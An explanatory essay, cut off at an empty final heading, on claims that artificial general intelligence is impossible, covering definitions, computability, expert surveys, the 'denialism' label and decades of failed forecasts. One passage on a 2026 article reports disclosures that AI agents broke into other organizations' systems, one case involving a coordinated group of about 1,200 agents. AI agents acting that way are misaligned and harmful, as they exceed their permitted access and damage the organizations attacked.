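# Is machine intelligence impossible? The arguments of those who deny it, and the views of the world that would rule it out

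## What is denied when people deny that AI is possible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do, or learn to do, any intellectual task a human can. Some people hold that no such machine will ever exist. Many of them argue from general doubt, pointing to decades of hype or to how little anyone knows about the mind. Others name a specific feature that they say intelligence needs and machines cannot have, such as a soul or a living body.

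Both kinds of argument are hard to assess until it is clear what their proponents deny. "AI is impossible" can express at least five different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

### What "impossible" can mean

The boldest claim is that AGI is logically or mathematically impossible, as a largest prime number is. *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ICBTheory, says AGI is impossible in this sense: "Not morally, not practically. Mathematically." The argument draws on limits to what anyone can compute, on information theory, and on the claim that most real-world problems can't be compressed into anything simpler. A home-made theory announced on a forum carries little authority, but the post states the claim without qualification. If the claim is right, no new hardware or discovery in physics could make AGI possible.

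A different claim is that the laws of nature, or the kind of thing a brain is, make machine intelligence impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a version of it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they start from the premise that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system. They add that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. Their reasons are only partly mathematical, though they call them mathematical, because mathematics alone can't show that the brain is a system of this sort. Like ICBTheory's claim, theirs is that AGI is impossible in principle, which is stronger than saying that it is too hard or too expensive.

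A weaker claim is that AI is impossible in practice. In The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* (2025), the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu argues that AGI is something human beings "could never hope to have". Near the end, though, he describes a world in which they could have it, with universal surveillance and neural implants that transmit every private joke to the machine as soon as it arises. He finds that world repellent, but if enough surveillance would make AGI possible, then no law of logic or nature rules it out.

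Other people deny only that present methods will produce general intelligence. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn very slowly, and that scaling them up (more data, more computing power, larger models) will not fix this. The argument does not cover machines of other designs.

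The mildest denial is "not soon". Bouchard holds this view too. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025) gives AGI essentially no chance within seven years, and the later post on scaling puts the odds below 1 in 1,000 before the end of 2032. But Bouchard expects that some approach beyond today's language models will eventually do better. People who say "not soon" often also say "not with present methods", but either claim could be true without the other. A new method could arrive next year, or the present ones could succeed after forty years of slow work.

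The stronger claims on this list imply the weaker ones. If mathematics forbids AGI, then nobody will build it by 2032. The reverse inference fails, but people often make it, usually by treating a missed deadline as evidence about what could ever happen. Titles don't help much in telling these claims apart. Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) makes a prediction, which could be true even if AGI is possible.

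### Which machine?

"AI" must be defined as carefully as "impossible". Chess programs are AI, and nobody denies that they exist. The dispute is over AGI, and definitions of AGI require quite different levels of ability.

The standard in OpenAI's charter, quoted in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), is the ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues (2023), in a framework from Google DeepMind, grade systems on how well they perform and how widely. Their performance scale runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled human, to "superhuman", better than everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that, in their account, the potential to replace human labor is enough, whether or not anyone deploys the system. For example, a machine that could do a lawyer's work would count even if the law barred it from practice.

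In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a theory that psychologists based on a century of human test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These models are now old, so their scores mainly illustrate the method. Their definition leaves out physical skills and specialized professional know-how, so a machine could meet it and still fall short of OpenAI's definition.

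Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose a more abstract definition. They average a system's expected performance over every goal that a computer program could score, weighting each goal by the length of the shortest program that specifies it. A system is an AGI if its average is at least human-level. This definition is more precise, but nobody can run the full test.

A denial that AGI is possible is of little use unless its author says which machine it concerns. Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. If they are right about the standards, the claim that AGI is impossible is false. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* disputes the inference, arguing that Chen and colleagues' successive tiers of tests do not all measure one fixed property. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies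 that "human-level intelligence" names a well-defined property at all.

### Doing any task and learning to do any task

Smith-Ruiu's essay is instructive because he later corrected it. He began with a common definition of AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do." One such task is speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers in one province of Uzbekistan. ChatGPT did this badly in March 2025. Smith-Ruiu expected it to improve by 2027, but thought it would never master everything people do with language, because there are endlessly many such tasks. Some village speaks a variety that nobody has named, twin boys call cows "bows" to get a reaction from their mother, and two lovers say "cleepy" for "sleepy". On his argument, anyone who announces that a machine can now do "any" task has drawn an arbitrary line.

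He considered the reply that engineers could quickly adapt the machine to the village's speech. He answered that there would always be infinitely many such adaptations left to make. By the same reasoning, he argued, an English-only system would already count as AGI, since someone could adapt it to Russian.

In a follow-up in The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu conceded that he had attacked the wrong target. Defenders of AGI mean a system "capable in principle of learning to perform" every task, not one that can already do so. Such a system need not know Karakalpak, but when it encounters the language it must be able to work out the sounds and grammar, make educated guesses, and learn to converse, as a human linguist might.

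This one-word correction matters to the argument. No human can do every task that humans can do. Almost nobody speaks Karakalpak, for example. If AGI required every human skill, then human intelligence would not be general either. People do meet the standard of being able to learn, at least roughly. This standard also answers the worry about endless adaptations, because what matters is whether the machine adapts itself or engineers have to adapt it. The twins' private word also looks like less of a barrier, since a human stranger wouldn't know it either and would need only some time in the car to learn it.

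Smith-Ruiu also admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual", so that teasing one's mother came to count as a relevant task. He stood by this, because he thinks that people act mostly from desire and feeling, and that talk of intellectual tasks leaves out much of human life. That may well be true, but it is an objection to measuring people by intellectual tasks, and a machine could still perform them all.

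### Performance without understanding

Some descriptions of AGI include consciousness. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) presents the general notion of AGI as a machine with all the capabilities one can consider human, "with consciousness, with intelligent learning capabilities, with thoughts", and then criticizes that definition. Anyone who adopts it can deny AGI by denying machine consciousness, without making any claim about what machines can do. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition, as does the definition at the start of this section.

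Performance is what a system can do, judged by its behavior. Understanding is a grasp of what the task is about. Consciousness is the having of experiences. A routine from elementary logic shows that the lack of the last two need not damage performance. A tautology is a formula that comes out true whatever the facts are, for instance "if A and B, then A". To test it, write down the four combinations of true and false for A and B, and work out the whole formula on each line:

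| A | B | A and B | If A and B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true |

A formula is a tautology if the last column of its truth table contains only "true". Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), uses this test as a standard example of a procedure that a person can follow by rote. A clerk who doesn't know what a tautology is will get the right answer if he fills in the table correctly, and so will a computer. The computer's answers would still be correct even if a philosopher proved that it understands and feels nothing.

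The example does not show that every intellectual task can be done by rote, and finding a new theorem may take real understanding. Someone who believes this can use "machines do not understand" as a premise in an argument about performance, with the conclusion that machines will not find new theorems. Without such a link between understanding and performance, denying that machines understand does not count against the possibility of AGI. Achieving AGI may not establish consciousness either. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) proposes tests for consciousness and treats AGI as neither necessary nor sufficient for passing them.

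### What computers can compute

Both sides of this dispute draw on the theory of computation, and both sometimes claim more than it supports. The theory's central ideas date from 1936, when a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Logicians call a procedure an effective method if it has finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, requires nothing beyond paper and pencil, and takes no insight or ingenuity. Truth tables and long multiplication are both effective methods.

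Alan Turing, the British mathematician, described an idealized machine that works as such a clerk does. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines each step from the present state and the symbol under the head. The machine writes a symbol, moves one square left or right and enters its next state, or else halts. If a row of strokes stands for a number and the head starts on the leftmost stroke, the machine needs only two rules to add one: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and halt. Harder jobs take more rules of the same kind.

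Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. It is a bare logical model of nearly every modern digital computer. Something is computable if a Turing machine can work it out, and some things are not computable. Programs can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than any list can hold, so some real numbers have no program that generates their digits. No Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt or run forever.

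Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently reached the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Logicians accept it largely because very different attempts to define "effective" precisely have all arrived at the same class of functions. Turing thought every argument for the thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition.

People often mistake the Church-Turing thesis for the much broader claim that a Turing machine can imitate any machine. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland points out that the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrongly credits Turing with proving roughly this. Turing's thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote, so claims about all physical systems, such as the physicist David Deutsch's, need separate support.

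Copeland illustrates the difference with an imaginary device, an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. Suppose it writes 0 on a spare square and then imitates some other machine, changing the 0 to 1 if that machine halts. After two moments the square shows correctly whether the other machine halts, whichever machine it was. Such a device may be physically impossible, but it is consistent with both logic and the Church-Turing thesis.

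So a believer in AGI cannot cite the thesis as proof that a computer can do what a brain does, because a brain may not work like a clerk with a rule book. A skeptic also cannot conclude that humans have something machines lack just because no Turing machine can compute a particular function. The skeptic still has to show that humans can compute it and that no other machine anyone could build could do so.

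### Two tests

These distinctions suggest a test for arguments. An argument names a specific barrier only if it answers all of the following:

1. What do machines lack?
2. Why does intelligence need it?
3. What will machines therefore fail to do?

"Machines have no soul" answers only the first question. Smith-Ruiu does better. He thinks machines lack the affection and mischief that human speech mostly serves, and he makes a real prediction that in 2027 they will still not have mastered the emotional resonances that Karakalpak has for a particular five-year-old. But he has trouble with the second question. He ties feeling to language as people live it rather than to intellectual tasks, so the barrier he has perhaps found isn't a barrier to AGI.

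Behind many arguments of this kind stands a whole view of the world: that minds are immaterial, say, or that the brain does something no computer can follow. A view of the world rules AGI out only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is consistent.
2. It allows for human intelligence.
3. It excludes machine performance, and not merely machine understanding or consciousness.
4. Something could show it to be wrong.

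The second condition is easy to overlook. ICBTheory's post argues that any general intelligence, "especially AGI", is structurally impossible under certain conditions. If those conditions also hold for people, the argument implies that people are not generally intelligent, so it must contain a mistake.

The fourth condition requires people who hold a view to stand by its observable consequences. This is fair even though a metaphysical view could be true and untestable, because any view that meets the third condition already implies that there are things machines will not do, and anyone can observe whether machines do them. If its holders name a task, watch a machine perform it, and then decide that the task never needed intelligence, their view excludes nothing. The requirement is gentler for a claimed mathematical proof, because a single invalid step is enough to show the proof wrong.

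## Who says it is impossible, and is "denialism" a fair word?

Probably only a minority of AI researchers think AGI is impossible. The size of that minority is hard to measure because pollsters usually ask when a certain kind of machine will exist and offer "never" as one of the answers. "Never" is a weaker claim than "impossible", since someone may think that AGI is possible but that nobody will ever build it, perhaps because it would cost too much. But anyone who thinks a machine is impossible should answer "never", so the number of "never" answers is an upper limit on how many respondents think it impossible.

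### What the surveys asked

Müller and Bostrom (2016) report two surveys in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One is a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years since AI research's founding meeting at Dartmouth College. The other is their own poll of four groups of researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a third, in which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, put a single question to Fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. All three surveys are about when a certain kind of machine will arrive, but the kind differs in each.

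| Who answered | The machine in question | Replies | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience at AI@50, 2006 | Can "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–13 | Can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 170 of 549 | 1.2%, 4.1% or 16.5%, depending on the probability in question |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | Is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" | 80 of 193 | 25% |

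The 41% at AI@50 may overstate expert support for the deniers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) relays cautions from Luke Muehlhauser, who has written on AI forecasts, that many of the voters were probably college students and that some people may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. The audience also included every living participant of the 1956 meeting, other prominent researchers, a few theoreticians and some graduate students.

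Two more votes from the same day suggest that the wording did matter. The organizers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 19 of 89 voters (21%) said never. When they asked the same about the brain's architecture, 15 of 110 (14%) said never. Both questions drew fewer votes than the earlier one, but the second drew only 13 fewer, which can't account for the fall from 50 "nevers" to 15. So a good many people in the room seem to have thought both that we will one day know enough to simulate human thought and that no machine will ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence. These views are consistent if "every aspect" includes more than thought.

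Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in their own poll by avoiding terms such as "human-level" and defining their machine by what it can do. They told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and asked for the year by which the machine would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year for any of the three. The 28 people who ticked it at 90% were saying only that the chance would never get that high, as someone who put the eventual chance at 80% would have done. A respondent who thought the machine impossible would have to tick "never" at all three levels. Only two people ticked it at 10%, so on the face of it at most two of the 170 respondents thought the machine impossible.

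That number is less reliable than it looks. When asked earlier which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents (some thirty people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Nearly all of them must then have given a year by which the machine had a 10% chance of existing. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough, but Müller and Bostrom offer no explanation. The sample also leans toward believers. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI answered. Researchers who find the subject silly are likely to ignore the survey. A machine that can do most jobs is also a lower bar than AGI, so a respondent could believe such a machine is possible and still deny that AGI is.

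Etzioni's survey has the opposite fault, because it was about superintelligence, which is harder to reach than human-level intelligence. Twenty of the 80 Fellows who replied said we will never achieve it, but a Fellow who expects machines to equal people at everything and then improve no further would have given that answer too.

The best-known recent figure comes from a survey of 475 people, about a fifth of them students, in the AAAI's March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% rated the scaling up of existing AI as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was about methods, not about whether AGI is possible or when it might arrive, so Yarrow Bouchard, who expects some other approach to do better, could have given the same answer. The 76% is also probably a share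 of only some of the 475, since respondents chose which topics to answer on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on robots and bodies.

Another part of AAAI (2025) suggests what these doubters may believe instead. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. These respondents seem to think that the field has chosen the wrong method, though the question left little room for the view that no method will work. The chapter on robots and bodies goes further and finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance. All of these opinions predate the models of the last eighteen months, and the same people might answer differently now.

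### When denial becomes denialism

Deniers may be in the minority, but they are denialists only if they reject well-supported findings and won't let any evidence change their arguments. The word doesn't fit someone who rejects a guess, however stubbornly, or someone who is mistaken about a solid finding but would give way to a good experiment.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, assembles a similar definition from dictionaries in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*: the systematic rejection of "established facts, evidence, or consensus". The word "consensus" makes his version looser. It is also where the comparison with climate science, which people who use the label tend to have in mind, starts to break down. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, and they can show their measurements to anyone who doubts it. Researchers who expect a machine that can do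 most jobs by 2040 agree on a forecast. They may have excellent reasons for it, but they can't show anyone the machine. (Some people do say that AGI is already here, as Chen and colleagues did, but that claim is itself in dispute.)

Claims about what existing machines can do are different, because anyone can check them. Stevens accepts that it would be denialism to say that AI systems never improve, or that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are fake and have no users. So the word has a proper use here, but people rarely apply it to those who say that AGI is impossible, and the word's history shows how they came to apply it to others.

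### Russell's charge against his own field

In October 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused his colleagues of "various forms of denial" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Most of his examples concern the danger of AI. One is the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Another is the argument that we can always switch the machine off.

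One example does concern possibility. A report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, says "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". As far as Russell knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the report gives no argument or evidence for the claim, and wondered what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain.

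He is right that a claim this large needs an argument, but he reads a good deal into the sentence. It is about superhuman robots, includes the word "probably", and does not mention human-level AI. The opinion was also less new than he thought, since fifty people had voted "never" in the hall at Dartmouth and twenty AAAI Fellows had given the same answer about superintelligence. The AI100 panel was at most the first to put the opinion in print.

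The sentence is denialism only if the people who wrote it would ignore good evidence, and Russell doesn't show that they would. His question about atoms also has possible answers. Someone who thinks the mind is not made of atoms won't accept the terms of the question, and Landgrebe and Smith believe they have found a reason in the mathematics of complex systems. They may all be wrong, but each offers something a critic can examine.

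Russell was one of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey, and AI Impacts notes that he chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni's headline for the results was that most experts see AI as less of a threat than readers might think. Russell is one of the experts most worried about AI, yet he gave the answer that Etzioni's readers would take as a sign of calm. Experts' opinions about dates don't reveal their opinions about danger or possibility.

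### How the word spread

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) adapts its definition of AI risk denial from an account of climate change denial. Under this definition, people are in denial if they reject what scientists agree on about the dangers of AI, dismiss it, or doubt it without good reason. The term therefore applies to people who deny the dangers of AI. Yampolskiy includes "Superintelligence is Impossible" in a long list of objections, but he remarks that most people who raise it still give superintelligence some tiny probability. He argues that even a tiny probability is too much when the whole future is at stake. This may be a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't bear on whether superintelligence is possible.

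Yampolskiy uses the word "denialism" more carefully than many later writers. He calls the denial of any risk from existing systems "pure denialism", but recommends the word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because nobody can test a system that does not exist and the evidence is weaker. Most people think AGI does not exist yet either, so by his rule someone who says it never will exist is a skeptic.

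Yampolskiy's appeal to consensus is less convincing. He relies chiefly on the consensus among AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they already thought the danger was real. When skeptics point out that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents them, and that truth isn't decided by vote anyway, since 2 + 2 = 5 would still be wrong if every mathematician believed it. The second point is correct, and it applies equally to a majority that agrees with him.

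The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies the word to three kinds of journalism. Some journalists present chatbots as incompetent, others dismiss them as "stochastic parrots" that only match patterns, and others argue that the economic effects of AI will be small. None of these is a claim that AGI is impossible, and a journalist could hold all three views and still expect AGI by 2050.

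The first kind comes closest to deserving the name, because it is about what present machines can do, which a reader can check. Mounk's best example is a *New Yorker* essay by Jia Tolentino, who calls AI "frankly gross" and admits that she has never used ChatGPT. Judging a tool harshly without trying it is at least a bad way to find out what it can do. She could still object to it on moral grounds, though, and "gross" sounds rather like a moral objection. Mounk's label hardly fits the articles on the economy. He concedes that the promised gains in productivity have so far failed to appear, and explains that large organizations are slow to change. He may well be right, but he is then disagreeing with some economists about the future, where there is no established finding for them to reject.

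Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, went furthest in his article "The rise of AI denialism", published in the online magazine Big Think. It criticizes pundits who say that chatbots produce "slop", that progress is ending or that the AI boom is a bubble. Rosenberg thinks society is in denial, the first of the five stages of grief. He thinks people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy", so they deny what is coming, which makes it harder for them to prepare for the risks.

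### The replies

Rosenberg's article soon drew two replies from very different sources. Stevens, in Mind Matters, points out that Rosenberg confuses denial, a common psychological reaction to bad news, with denialism, the rejection of established facts. A person can be in denial about a forecast, but showing this requires first showing that the forecast is right, which a theory about their feelings can't do. Stevens also complains that Rosenberg names none of the pundits he attacks. In his view the label "poisons the well", meaning that it discredits speakers in advance so that nobody will consider what they say.

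The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objects instead to the label's implication that critics of AI are frightened, ill-informed or engaged in wishful thinking. She says they understand the industry's story and reject it. They do not accept that AI is inevitable or that it will bring unlimited productivity, and they want to talk about stolen artwork, devalued labor and data centers. She says Rosenberg and his allies treat anyone who rejects their premises as no longer part of the debate.

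This answers the charge of denialism well, because much of what Bender defends is a refusal to go along with a project. Whether a town should accept a data center is a question about what people want, and nobody can be a denialist about that. A labor organizer who fights the use of chatbots may even think they are highly capable, since a machine that couldn't do the work would threaten the workers less.

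The business professor Ethan Mollick had asked critics to push AI as hard as they can and see where it fails. Bender declined, saying it isn't her job to test products for tech companies. That is a reasonable answer from someone who opposes the industry, but it doesn't help anyone arguing that machines can't do certain things. A skeptic who predicts that machines will fail at a task has to care about the results, whoever runs the test.

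"Denialist" is the wrong word for Bender, even though she denies that "AI" is a thing and Stevens's examples of real denialism include the statement "AI doesn't exist". She describes language models and image generators as real systems that do real harm. She objects to giving a mixed collection of software one grand name, because the name makes it look like a single force with a destiny.

### After GPT-6 Astra

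The quarrel grew sharper in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and some industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Dwayne Monroe (2026) writes that critics such as Bender, Timnit Gebru, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij then faced a growing wave of online attacks, many of them misogynistic. In his view, the believers treat a request for evidence as heresy. If so, they are refusing to consider evidence, which is what they accuse the skeptics of doing. Monroe also claims that corporations have "surely" orchestrated part of the abuse, but he offers no evidence for this.

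Five days later David Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, used the word in Yampolskiy's sense, for people who deny the danger. He drew on disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta over the summer that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, in one case in a coordinated group of some 1,200. Anyone who denied that these break-ins took place would be rejecting a well-supported finding. But the prediction that AI may wipe out humanity within a decade, which Futrelle also reports, goes well beyond what the incidents establish. Neither the break-ins nor the prediction settles whether AGI is possible. Futrelle observes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. They did their damage by being persistent and well organized, so a person could think AGI impossible and still find them alarming.

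An article in the British magazine Prospect made the critics' case that same autumn. It describes AGI as an arbitrary "grab-bag" of abilities that happen to be technically achievable and commercially useful, and calls the idea "scientifically meaningless". This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible, because that claim is also meaningless if the term is.

### Motives

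Each side has a theory of why the other believes what it does. Russell suspects tribalism, an urge to defend the field when outsiders seem to attack it. Yampolskiy lists salaries, stock options and the fear of regulation, and quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth. Mounk calls the doubts "cope". On the other side, Bender notes that Rosenberg is the head of an AI company and that the industry's money buys policymakers' attention. Monroe sees desperation in the attacks on critics and attributes that desperation to rising costs and public resistance to data centers. According to Prospect, the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and warnings of doom add to that myth.

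Both lists include money, but with opposite effects. Yampolskiy thinks people with a financial stake in AI play down what it might become so that regulators leave them alone. The critics in Prospect think such people play it up, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Both could be true of different people, or of the same people in front of different audiences. But if the same motive can explain either belief, we can't use it to judge which belief is correct.

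Even a motive that pushes people toward only one conclusion doesn't show whether that conclusion is true. Yampolskiy uses the example of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Their interest in selling cigarettes explains why they said so, but we know that cigarettes cause cancer because researchers studied smokers. If those studies had shown that cigarettes were safe, the companies would have had the same interest and been right.

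Motives matter when someone's word is all there is to go on. When a company announces an unpublished result from its own model, it is sensible to ask what the company stands to gain. Motives also matter in surveys, where people give dates without reasons, so it helps to know that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had cared enough about AGI to attend a conference on it. With an argument, the reader can check the premises instead. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model a brain well enough to run it on a computer, and readers can judge whether they are right by examining what they say about brains and models, whatever their motives for writing the book.

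## Do decades of failed promises count against machine intelligence?

We usually have only the forecaster's word that AGI will arrive by a certain year, and such forecasts have a poor record. AI researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, governments and investors have funded the work, and the promised dates have passed without them. Many people conclude that AGI will never arrive. Their doubt is general, since they don't identify anything that machines lack, but that doesn't make it a bad argument. Most of us would stop lending money to a man who had promised for ten years to repay it next month, even if we didn't know why he hadn't paid.

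### The promises and what became of them

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known early forecasts. In a November 1957 talk, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), he said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he claimed that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific discovery in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any human in 1994, give or take ten years.

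In Britain, an official report made the argument from AI's record of failed promises. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to judge AI as an outsider, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In a section of the *Lighthill Report* (1973) headed "Past disappointments", he wrote that discoveries had produced the promised major impact "in no part of the field". He found that enormous sums spent on machine translation had produced very little of use, speech programs could handle only tiny vocabularies, and handwriting recognition looked "completely out of reach". Some respected scientists were still telling him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s, and he thought it wise to compare such predictions with the outcomes of earlier ones. Britain's academic establishment lost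 confidence in AI for almost a decade.

American funders were disappointed too. The government cancelled its spending on machine translation after a critical review in 1966. Funding for neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models, dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple ones had severe limits. In the 1980s companies did well with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow job, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senior researchers had seen such enthusiasm before. At a panel in 1984 they warned that inflated hopes could end in disaster, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also points to the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money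 and missed its goals.

In an October 2025 lecture quoted by R&D World, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that he had been hearing "we're working on it, we're going to solve it next year" for a quarter of a century. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. Marcus's complaint, however, is about language models and the faith that more data will fix them, and he does not claim that AGI is impossible. He wants researchers to build hybrid systems with specialized parts, and suggests that AGI may be the wrong goal for now.

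Some of the record is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", and people still repeat the line. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article is a poor source, since it also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also thinks that Simon's forecast of 1960 sounds milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This seems too generous, because Simon still said that machines would be able to do every job. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. Muehlhauser is more convincing about the 1980s, when companies were mostly selling narrow products, so the slump that followed was not the failure of an attempt at AGI.

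The famous optimists also didn't speak for everyone. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists working in or close to AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that 17 expected human-level AI within twenty years, 20 chose fifty years and 26 chose more than fifty. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of these answers had not yet proved wrong. The fifty-year predictions expired in 2022, but those of the largest group, the 26 who chose more than fifty years, have still not been proved wrong.

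### What bad forecasts are evidence of

A forecast may fail because the thing can't be done or because the forecaster had no idea how long it would take. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give good reason to suspect the forecasters. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI can do neither. They assembled 95 dated forecasts. Of the 62 they attributed to experts, 21 put AGI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

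Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with everyone else was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had arrived at a forecast, not who they were. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again. Of the forecasts by researchers working on AGI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are thin, but that answer seems to be most popular among people who had chosen to work on AGI.

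This should also trouble people who forecast that AGI will never arrive. They have had no more practice than the optimists, and they will never be able to confirm that they were right.

If the forecasters are as bad as they look, we should ignore them. That removes one reason to believe in AGI, but it doesn't give us a reason to doubt it. If a man predicts rain every evening, whatever the sky looks like, a month of dry days is a good reason to stop listening to him. The dry days may also be evidence about the climate, but his failed predictions add nothing to that evidence.

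The argument from profit has the same limit. The AI Now Institute says that AI companies use the promise of AGI as a sales pitch, because investors will keep paying for data centers as long as something enormous seems close. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI by its ability to generate $100 billion in profits. If a company would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, its announcement shouldn't change our opinion. It is therefore a mistake to treat the sales pitch as evidence that AGI is coming, as the investors do, or as evidence that it is impossible.

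Researchers have also had reasons to promise less. Ten of them met at Lake Como in 1972 to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence, and several said it was too early to speculate. Powell (2023) calls this claim disingenuous and links it to threats to their funding.

Other critics compare belief in AGI to a religion that promises a superior being and eternal life. In one version of this idea, researchers hope that AI will save them from death, so they should tend to forecast its arrival for just before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 forecasts against the life expectancy of the people who made them, and only 12 fell within five years of it, which is weak support for the idea. Even strong support would leave the main question open, for the same reason that the tobacco companies' motives did.

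The comparison with conspiracy theories is more interesting because it concerns how believers in machine intelligence treat evidence. Critics who make it say that believers explain away every missed date and choose a new one without changing their opinion. Whether that is unreasonable depends on how much a missed date should change someone's opinion, which can partly be calculated.

### The latest machine

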